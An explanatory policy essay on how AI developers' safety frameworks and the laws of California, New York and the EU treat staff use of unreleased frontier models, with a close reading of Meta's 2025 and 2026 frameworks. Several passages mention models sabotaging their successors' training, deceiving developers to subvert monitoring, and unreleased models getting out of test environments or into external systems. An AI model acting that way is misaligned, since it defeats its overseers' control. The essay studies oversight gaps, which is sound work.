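# Silence on Internal Use in the Safety Frameworks of Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Smaller AI Developers

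## Safety frameworks, deployment and internal use

A safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes on how it will identify and manage catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The company names the dangerous abilities it will look for, describes how it will test for them and what protections it will add if it finds them, and sets conditions for stopping. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework and Meta the Frontier AI Framework. "Frontier" is the industry's word for models at the leading edge of capability.

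Many frameworks deal mainly with the release of a model outside the company. Internal use is any use by the developer's own staff and automated systems, before or after release, including testing the model, writing code with it and running experiments with it. Internal deployment is narrower and means making a model available for work inside the company, as distinct from testing it. External deployment means giving access to anyone outside the company, whether through a product, a programming interface or a download. Several frameworks have detailed rules for external deployment but no provision on internal use.

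METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the frameworks of twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or TFAIA), New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that built on them. What those laws require on internal use is separate from what a company has written in its own policy.

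### The parts of a framework

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the logic of a safety framework as "if-then". If a model has a certain ability, the developer must take certain measures before going further. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires extra safeguards. Developers choose their thresholds by threat modelling, which means working out how someone might use a model to cause a disaster and at which steps the model would make a difference. According to METR, the most common thresholds cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The last kind, called an AI R&D threshold, applies to models that can do AI research or greatly speed it up.

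OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European rules, has three tiers for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches the second tier when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Before deployment, OpenAI runs evaluations, which are tests whose scores serve as proxies for real ability. Some evaluations can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but none alone proves that it has, so OpenAI also considers attempts by human experts to draw out harmful behaviour and tests by outside parties. When it could not rule out a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed it. OpenAI then applies safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If so, it may approve the model for further development, for internal use "where applicable", and for deployment.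 Each company judges for itself what "acceptable" means, and METR noted in an earlier edition of its survey, from March 2025, that there was no consensus.

The two main kinds of safeguard are weight security and what METR calls deployment mitigations. Weight security is meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Deployment mitigations include filters and limits on who may use a model. METR found weight security in eleven of the twelve frameworks and deployment mitigations in all of them.

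Fewer frameworks include conditions for stopping, with nine covering deployment and eight covering development. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for halting development, and Cohere for neither. A commitment to halt development applies while only staff have the model. A commitment to halt deployment applies during that period only if "deployment" includes the company's own use, which the frameworks often leave unclear. METR sorts the frameworks by nine common elements, and internal use is not one of them.

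### The Seoul commitments

Most of the twelve frameworks stem from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI were among the sixteen original signatories, as were Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Four more companies joined later. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025, so many first versions date from the same few weeks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the commitments were announced, though Google DeepMind had published its first version only four days earlier, on 17 May.

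*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), whose full text is available in AGORA, a public archive of AI governance documents, pairs development with deployment almost everywhere. The companies undertake to "develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly". They will assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They will also set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below those thresholds.

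The framework does not discuss internal use. The word "internal" appears in connection with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), evaluations and company governance. The framework includes a promise to invest in "insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights, but the concern there is that an employee might steal the model. It does not address what an employee might do by using the model, and it does not define "deploy".

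The terms "lifecycle" and "develop" are broad enough to cover a model that only staff can use, and the commitment to look at "foreseeable use and misuse" is not confined to customers. But nothing in the commitments would have prompted a company to write a rule about its own staff. A company that turned them into a framework paragraph by paragraph in late 2024 could have followed their structure faithfully without addressing internal use.

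### From training to release

Suppose a large developer is building a new language model. The developer first trains it on enormous amounts of text, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Even during training, the model may take actions as well as produce text, because many of the tasks involve running code or using software tools.

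Next, or in parallel, staff test the model by running the evaluations that the framework calls for, trying to provoke bad behaviour and comparing it with its predecessor. At some point they start using it for real work. Engineers give it programming jobs, researchers let it design and run experiments, and it may operate for hours without anyone watching each step. This is internal deployment, and it can begin while training continues on a later version of the same model. The company then gives limited access to some outsiders, perhaps specialist testers or a few customers. General release comes last, when the company offers the model in a product or a programming interface, or publishes the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight release). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the sequence in much the same way, with headings that run from research through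 internal deployment to external deployment.

A rule that covers only release first applies near the end of this sequence. If any external deployment triggers it, it takes effect when the first outsider gets access, but if the trigger is "public" deployment or general availability, it may not take effect until the last stage, after outside testers and chosen customers have had access. Until then, a developer can fully comply with the rule while thousands of employees use the model every day.

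A rule that requires evaluations before deployment gives some protection during internal use, because companies will usually run them while the model is still in-house. METR reports that frameworks typically call for evaluations during training as well. But a release-only rule requires results and safeguards only by launch, so staff may use the model for months before either is in place. If the company never launches the model, the rule sets no deadline.

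Some safety rules apply before deployment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in passages that METR reprints, a model that reaches a "High" threshold needs suitable security during development and safeguards against the associated harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches the more severe "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development too, "irrespective of deployment plans". In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework and introducing safeguards earlier in development, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the following month, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would create a decision point before most staff use.

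### Why staff use can carry risk

Some of the harms that safety frameworks address can occur without an external release. The clearest example is a model that does AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that bring about a "dramatic acceleration", meaning roughly two years' worth of progress in one. Anthropic's concern is that the other dangers on its list would then develop very quickly too, and a model can have this effect even if only its developer uses it. For a similar reason, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety case reviews, previously held before external launches, to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. In these reviews, it sets out in detail how it has reduced a risk to a manageable level.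 Employees may also have tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, so an insider who wanted help with a weapon or a cyberattack could be better placed than any customer. For models past its research threshold, Anthropic recommends controls that bind even the chief executive.

The model itself may also act against instructions, which is a particular concern inside a developer's own systems. Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage to be most relevant, in the near term, to models in heavy use at major AI companies, since these could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) ranks internal deployments, together with the company's most advanced training runs, as its highest-risk workloads, because they combine strong abilities with access to tools, networks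 and sensitive systems. These concerns are largely the developers' own forecasts. However, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model got into external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. That happened in a test and not in everyday staff use, so it shows only that a model can cause trouble outside the company before release. Other threats arise mainly after release. An outsider who wants help with a chemical weapon, for example, generally can't use the model until then, so a framework written chiefly with that person in mind will naturally concentrate on release.

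### Four kinds of text

Frameworks treat internal use in different ways that are easy to confuse. The middle column below gives an invented example sentence for each type.

| Kind of text | Invented example | Effect on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Express coverage | "We apply these safeguards before staff use the model for research." | The duty applies, within whatever limits the text sets. |
| Express exclusion | "This policy does not apply to models available only to our employees." | No duty applies. |
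| General words | "We manage severe risks when developing and deploying our models." | Open to argument. |
| No relevant words | "We complete our review before public launch." | No duty, unless a reader can derive one from the purpose of the whole. |

A text is silent on internal use if it has no provision on the subject, whether it uses only general words or no relevant words at all. The Seoul commitments use general words. A text that expressly excludes internal use is not silent, because the developer has considered the matter and decided it. A silent text can be read to mean that the developer owes nothing until release (the exemption reading), or that words such as "deployment" and "development" already include the developer's own use (the implied-coverage reading).

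Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, explicitly covers internal use. It requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering all publicly deployed models. The report must also cover "internally deployed models" that Anthropic has determined could pose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly beyond those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, these include any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic determines between reports that it has an internal model well beyond those whose risks it has already publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

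This is a duty to report, and Anthropic's own judgement triggers it. Staff may already be using the model when the 30 days begin. Explicit coverage of internal use can also be narrow in other ways. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that the company has deployed externally "and in some cases internally". The internal cases are those where a model might get around human oversight. The same document defines systemic risk to include severe harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. That definition alone would leave open whether "use" includes use by OpenAI's own staff, but the phrase about internal cases makes clear that it sometimes does.

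## What California, New York and the EU require on internal use

OpenAI's phrase "development, storage, use, or deployment" also appears in California's TFAIA. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first American law to focus on developers of frontier models, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *California governor signs Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York has since passed a close copy, the European Commission has gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models, and six companies have signed a voluntary pledge at the White House. Of these, the two state laws deal with internal use most directly.

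### California

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines "deploy" as giving a third party access to a frontier model so that it can use, modify or copy the model or combine it with other software. A company's own employees are not a third party, so internal use is not deployment. Publishing the weights for download counts as deployment, as does a private preview for a few paying customers. The definition excludes access that a company gives outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so months of outside testing may not count as deployment. The Act defines "affiliate" but not "third party", so it is unclear whether a company deploys a model by giving a sister company access to it.

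"Catastrophic risk" has a wider reach. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model's part in it must take one of these forms:

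- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

That definition lists the developer's "use" of a model separately from its "deployment." Deployment means supplying the model to outsiders, so "use" covers what a developer does with its own model. A model that escapes its developer's control during an in-house research project can therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the Act even if the company never deploys it.

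The main duties fall on "large frontier developers". A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Naver easily pass the revenue test, and xAI passes when its affiliates are included. Cohere and Magic are startups and may not pass, while G42 is a private group in Abu Dhabi whose revenue is harder to establish. The computing test is harder for outsiders to apply, because companies seldom publish how much computing a training run took.

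A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it approaches ten topics, two of which concern internal use. The developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A large developer whose published documents never mention internal use would have trouble showing that it complies. The description need not be in the developer's older safety policy, and OpenAI put its own in a separate document.

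The Act leaves the substance to the company. It sets no capability threshold for internal use, no test that a model must pass before staff get access and no list of safeguards. It also doesn't define "extensively". A developer could satisfy this part of the law by describing a fairly weak process. But once it has published the description, breaking it is a violation, and Davis Polk advises companies to treat their frameworks as regulatory requirements. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little. The Act also makes withdrawing a promise more awkward, because the company must publish the new text with a justification within 30 days of any material change.

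A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new model. It does not have to publish them for a model that only staff use. Instead, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. The California Legislature limited these summaries to internal use, although Davis Polk's note describes them as covering any catastrophic risk assessment.

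The public can read how a company plans to manage internal use, but not these summaries of what its assessments found. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. From January 2027, the Office will publish an anonymised yearly report on safety incidents, but the Act requires no such report on the internal-use summaries.

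Frontier developers, including those below the revenue line, must separately report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reporting form must record whether the incident involved internal use. Most kinds of incident require actual harm. The exception, which could involve an unreleased model, is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The Act also protects employees responsible for managing such risks when they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law. This protection matters more for internal use because few other people can observe it.

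No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The definition of catastrophic risk includes "use", so the ban covers false claims about safeguards on staff access as well as false claims about products.

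The civil penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. It applies to a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The ban on misleading statements also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause does not mention them. $1 million is a very small sum for Meta or Microsoft. The attorney general could count several violations, and a finding that a company had broken its own safety policy would be embarrassing, but the fine alone is unlikely to change how a large company uses its models.

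### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally took a different approach. In the version that the New York State Senate first passed, "deploy" meant "to use a frontier model" or to make one foreseeably available to third parties, so a developer that used a model internally would have deployed it. An early Senate print made an exception for what was reasonably necessary to train, develop or evaluate the model. That would have excluded ordinary research on the model from the definition, but probably not its use by staff to write product code.

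Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that definition with California's. Deploying a model in New York now means making it available to a third party, with the same exception for outside development and testing, so the developer's own use no longer counts. The definition of catastrophic risk has the same four words as California's, in the same order, and the tests for a large frontier developer also match.

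The legislature moved internal use into provisions of its own. A large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use and how it reviews safeguards before extensive internal use. California and New York require frameworks to cover the same topics in slightly different words, though the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the two states' frameworks identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, so a vague paragraph on internal use would be harder to defend there.

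New York also keeps more control over the confidential summaries. A large developer sends them every three months to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and can change the schedule only if the office agrees. The office may pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general, whereas California's Act doesn't provide for passing them on. The New York office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask for more information on internal use without a new statute. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

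The scope clause includes models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". "Operating" must cover something that "deployed" does not, most likely a model that the developer runs itself. A separate section bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. Under that wording, a company whose engineers in Manhattan work with an unreleased model would have to file even if no customer ever saw it. The statement covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contacts, so the office would learn little from it about how staff use the model.

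These duties begin on 1 January 2027. The ban on misleading statements matches California's, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalty for operating without a disclosure statement is $1,000 a day. Both states' laws exclude internal use from "deployment" but still regulate it. The later comparison of the two readings covers how far this helps in interpreting "deployment" where a company leaves the term undefined.

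### The European Union

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models depend instead on "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, whether for payment or free. The Act doesn't define "deployment", but it defines a "deployer" as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A company whose staff work with an AI system is therefore its deployer, which is almost the reverse of the American usage. This definition matters little here, however, because the duty to assess the gravest risks falls on the model's provider.

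Article 55 requires providers of models "with systemic risk" to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Like the American definitions, Article 55 lists use separately from supply to outsiders. But the American definitions refer to the developer's use, while Article 55 does not specify whose use it means and clearly includes use by customers.

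The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its chapter on safety and security follows the same division. Signatories agree not to proceed with developing a model, making it available on the market or using it unless they judge the systemic risks acceptable. They also agree to assess risk throughout the model's life, including before release. Their report to the EU's AI Office on each model must describe how they have used it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Developers do such work largely in-house, so "use" in the Code evidently covers more than use by customers. But the report is due around the time of release, when staff may already have worked with the model for months.

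Amazon, Cohere and Microsoft were on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta publicly refused to sign. The Act still applies to Meta, and since August 2026 it has allowed the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If a model is already on sale in Europe, its provider almost certainly must consider risks from its own staff's use as well. The dispute is over models that the company has not released, or never will. One argument against covering them is that a model kept inside the company has not reached anyone else, so the provider has not placed it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. And recital 97, in the Act's explanatory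 preamble, exempts a provider's own model when used in "purely internal processes", as long as these are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights.

The argument for coverage relies on the limits of that exemption, which does not apply if a model's internal work is essential to something the company sells. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat such a model as placed on the market. A model that checks every request to a commercial chatbot would be a clear case, but one that writes much of the chatbot's code is debatable. The same recital also treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which under the Act can mean supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. However, neither a recital nor the guidelines can create a duty that the articles lack, and it would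 be hard to apply any of this to a team in California whose work has no European connection.

The Act's two research exemptions further complicate how it applies to internal use. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A general-purpose model that the company also sells, or that its lawyers and salespeople use, would not qualify. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development *on* a model before it reaches the market or enters service, but not tests in real-world conditions. That exemption covers an engineer testing a new model for faults. It less clearly covers an engineer who has the same model write billing software, since the engineer is then using the model as a tool rather than studying it.

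The hardest case is a model that a company builds to do AI research and never sells. The company could argue that the model's sole purpose is scientific research, that no one has placed it on the market and that its use is purely internal. Opponents could reply that commercial product development is not scientific research, and that work on the next product is essential to providing a service to third parties. On the text alone, the company's argument seems stronger. If it is right, the Act is weakest for the kind of use that AI R&D thresholds are meant to catch.

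### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. A White House statement in December lists SpaceX instead of xAI; Elon Musk runs both. According to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed. Stan cites news reports that credit Meta's Mark Zuckerberg with the draft.

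The Accord sets out four layers of control: the company's own safety controls, an internal team that checks they work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the passage on safety controls. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

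In the Accord, "internal" describes who runs the controls. Neither account of the four layers includes a rule on staff use or a definition of deployment. A trained model that is used inside the company but has no outside users might therefore fall between the two stages, or might already count as deployed. The passage on hacking is not tied to a stage, so in that one respect the Accord does cover models in internal use. Mascellino notes that the passage followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had got beyond their test environments. Those episodes occurred during the companies' own testing.

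The signed text has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding, and when signed it had no penalties or timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dates were set in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, so it is not yet known whether they will mention employees. If a signatory that is also a large frontier developer writes those standards into its California framework, the state's attorney general could enforce them.

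### Definitions and developers compared

The last column covers only Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic.

| Instrument | Does "deployment" include internal use? | How it treats internal use | Developers it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFAIA (California) | No; it means supplying a third party | Framework must cover it; confidential summaries to the state | Any that pass both the computing and revenue tests. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Naver and xAI pass on revenue |
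| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | No; same definition | Same duties, "in detail"; scope includes "operating" a model | Same tests, for models with a link to New York |
| EU AI Act | No definition; a "deployer" is an organisation using a system itself | Risks from "use" count; coverage of unreleased models is in dispute | Any that place a model with systemic risk on the EU market, including Meta |
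| EU Code of Practice | Not its operative term; "use" is separate from making available | Use may go ahead only if risk is acceptable | Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft; xAI for the safety chapter (August 2025 list) |
| White House Accord | No definition in published accounts | No rule on staff use; controls on hacking apply at any stage | Meta, NVIDIA and xAI, voluntarily |

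## Meta's move from release rules to a defined category of internal deployment

Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025, almost eight months before California passed the TFAIA, and its second in April 2026, three months after the Act took effect. The first deals mainly with release, though it touches on internal use. The second defines internal deployment, sets tests for it and commits Meta to reporting on it, but drops a limit on staff access that the first contained.

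### The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

Version 1.1 of Meta's framework (Meta, 2025) addresses catastrophic outcomes that could result directly from "the development or release" of a frontier model. AGORA dates this text 3 February 2025. Meta's later change log lists the initial version under the same date and has no separate entry for 1.1.

The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta tests each model against "threat scenarios" from its threat modelling and assigns it to one of three thresholds.

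| Threshold | Test | Outcome | Who may have access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the scenario would not happen without it, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development | A small number of experts |
| High | The model gives significant help towards a scenario but does not enable it | Do not release | A core research team |
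| Moderate | The model gives no significant help | Release | No fixed limit |

Meta listed the access limits as security measures, alongside protections against hacking and theft of the weights, so their main purpose was evidently to stop the model from leaking. They would still have restricted internal use, because only a core research team would have had access to a high-risk model, and engineers elsewhere in the company could not have written code with it. But Meta did not say how large the team could be or what its members could do with the model, so they could have used it to design its successor.

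The glossary defines "release" to include "closed deployment", which covers models deployed internally or in Meta's products. A coding tool for fifty engineers therefore falls into the same category as an assistant in WhatsApp. When Meta assesses a model's risks, it considers the planned release, which may be internal. Meta also tests the safeguards of models it does not plan to release externally, including by trying to trick them into misbehaving, and takes into account that fewer people have access.

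Version 1.1 has some provisions on internal use, but it does not treat staff use as a source of danger. Its scenarios involve scammers, hackers and weapon-makers, and it has no threshold for loss of control. It mentions automated AI research only as an ability that might make a model easier to enhance, and it mentions deception only because it might spoil test results. Meta did not promise to report on internal use to anyone.

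The text is also inconsistent about whether high-risk models can be deployed internally. Under the glossary's definition, "do not release" rules out internal deployment too, but elsewhere Meta says only that it will not release such a model "externally". This made little practical difference, because the model had to stay with the core research team either way.

### Five types of deployment

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, covers catastrophic risks from the "development, deployment, and use" of frontier models. "Deployment" replaces "release" as the general term, and Meta divides it into five types:

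- **Internal deployment:** only Meta personnel have access.
- **Limited deployment:** Meta gives a final version to a few vetted outsiders.
- **Controlled deployment:** a small percentage of product users get the model before its wide launch.
- **Closed release:** the model is widely available in Meta's products, but outside partners do not get the weights.
- **Open release:** Meta publishes the weights.

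This use of "deployment" is broader than that in the Californian and New York laws, and it affects which models the framework covers. The framework defines a frontier model as one that Meta is developing "for deployment" and that either is trained with at least 10^26 computing operations or meets a test based on dangerous capabilities. A model can meet that test by being likely to exceed Meta's existing models in one of the framework's risk areas. Since internal deployment counts as deployment, a model intended only for staff can qualify as a frontier model.

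For each frontier model, Meta outlines the planned type of deployment in advance. After a review of the risk that remains with safeguards in place, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve deployment. If this rule applies to internal deployment, staff must wait for approval before using the model.

Meta's framework is less clear about when internal deployment begins. It defines "development" as training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model before deployment or release. Testing a model for faults is clearly development, and an Instagram engineer's use of the finished model to write code is clearly internal deployment. Using a half-trained model to run experiments for the next one could be either. The definitions do not separate the two by purpose, number of users or stage of training, so Meta decides. The distinction matters because a high-risk model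 needs safeguards before deployment, whereas development faces comparable conditions only at the critical threshold.

### Reports, cyber tests and loss of control

Meta promises to "regularly assess" catastrophic risk from internal use and, "as appropriate", to give the relevant authorities a summary in an internal-use risk report. The report will draw on monitoring and on tests designed around the ways an internal deployment could go wrong. Meta will also provide faster updates if it finds an unprecedentedly rapid increase in relevant capabilities.

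Meta makes a firm promise to assess, although it sets no fixed schedule. Its promise to report is weaker, because Meta decides when a report is appropriate and which authorities are relevant. That discretion matters less in California, where the TFAIA requires large frontier developers to send such summaries. Meta does not commit to publishing the reports, and it does not specify any finding that would make it withdraw a model from staff.

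The cybersecurity section has a more definite rule. Meta first gives the model simple hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. If the success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk moderate or lower and need not test further. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk for the planned deployment scenario, and "such deployment will not be implemented" until Meta has finished harder tests. These include breaking into a defended network of several machines and exploiting a serious flaw in widely used software. The section includes internal deployments among those Meta assesses, so as worded, the rule would also require staff to wait before using the model.

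Meta makes the least effort to bring out a model's abilities when it tests for internal deployment. It assesses only the "base model", which the framework does not define. For products and programming interfaces, it adds tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. For open-weight releases, it also fine-tunes the model. Testing without tools would be reasonable if employees only chatted with the model, but they may well give it tools and let it work for hours. A model that scores 70% without tools might exceed 75% with them, so Meta could clear it for staff based on a test that does not resemble their work. In the framework's section on public reporting, Meta says it assesses models with the tools available in the proposed deployment. Applying that practice to internal deployments would largely solve the problem.

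Loss of control is a new risk area in this version. Meta expects cyber, chemical and biological disasters to come more often from hostile use of closed or open-weight deployments, but says that loss of control may occur "with similar probability with any type of deployment, including internal deployment". Meta gives no figures for this judgement, but it follows from the two failures that the section describes, neither of which requires an outside user. In the first, Meta can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment, for example because AI-driven research produces new abilities faster than the company can test them. In the second, Meta can no longer monitor a model in operation.

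Meta first looks for warning signs, such as the ability to consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. If a model shows these signs, Meta gives it harder tests, including research tasks typical of a senior research engineer at Meta. If Meta concludes that the model could substantially contribute to a loss-of-control scenario, it does further analysis, including safety cases, to decide whether the risk is high or critical. Meta also expects some future assessments to require monitoring how staff use internally deployed models, but it says this in a section on emerging risks and does not commit to it at present.

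### Does the bar on deployment protect against staff use?

In the framework's main threshold table, Meta says it will deploy a high-risk model only after validating safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The glossary counts internal deployment as deployment, so together these passages would stop staff from using a high-risk model without such safeguards. But the glossary adds that not every requirement applies to every type of deployment, and it does not list the exceptions. Its only example is that requirements specific to controlled deployments are "called out where relevant".

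The sections on individual risks are not consistent with one another either.

| Risk area | What it says about internal use | Its own condition for deploying a high-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Meta tests the base model for internal deployments | A provisional high rating blocks that deployment until harder tests are complete |
| Chemical and biological | Internal usage can contribute to a critical rating | No *external* deployment without strong evidence that safeguards work |
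| Loss of control | The risk may be as likely internally as elsewhere | None; only the main table applies |

The word "externally" in the chemical and biological section is the best evidence that the main table does not cover use by Meta's staff. If the table already barred every type of deployment, Meta had little reason to add a narrower bar. Readers of legal texts often let a specific rule override a general one, and doing so here would make practical sense. The main fear is that someone outside Meta will use the model to make a weapon, and Meta's researchers need versions that do not refuse dangerous questions to find out what the model knows.

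But the two rules are compatible, because Meta can require safeguards for every deployment and stronger evidence for external ones. A bar on internal deployment would not stop researchers from testing an unrestricted model, because evaluation counts as development. The glossary's example also suggests that Meta marks requirements that apply only to certain types of deployment, and the main table has no such mark. The loss-of-control section relies entirely on that table. If the table did not cover internal deployment, Meta would have recognised a risk inside the company but set no condition for staff access until the model became critical.

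The framework is therefore better read as covering internal deployment when it comes to cybersecurity and loss of control risks, but either reading is defensible for chemical and biological risks. The choice of reading could have legal consequences because the TFAIA penalises large frontier developers for breaking their own frameworks.

Even if the bar covers staff, it may not require new safeguards. The table bases a model's risk rating on whether deployment could substantially contribute to a disaster, and that can depend on who gets access. In the cyber section, Meta explicitly rates risk for each deployment scenario. It could rate a model high-risk for a public chatbot but moderate for a small group of employees, and deploy it to those employees without new safeguards. That may be sensible for weapons risks, but it is harder to justify for loss of control, because Meta itself says keeping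 a model internal may not make that danger less likely.

A model can also reach the critical threshold for chemical and biological risks if it could meaningfully contribute to a threat scenario before full deployment, whether through stolen weights, internal usage or its own autonomy. Meta then continues development only if it can keep the risk acceptable.

Some of the changes since 2025 loosened the rules. According to the change log, the outcome at the critical threshold went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at the high threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The new table no longer confines a high-risk model to a core research team and instead requires "heightened access controls to model weights". Meta could restrict access to the weights and still let thousands of employees use the model. But more models may now reach the upper thresholds, because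 a model no longer has to "uniquely enable" a scenario to be critical, and it is high-risk if its deployment could be a material factor in one.

### What still depends on release

Meta publishes a preparedness report, its account of a model's risks and safeguards, for each closed or open release. It does not have to publish one for internal, limited or controlled deployments, so it may never have to tell the public what it found about a model that only its staff use.

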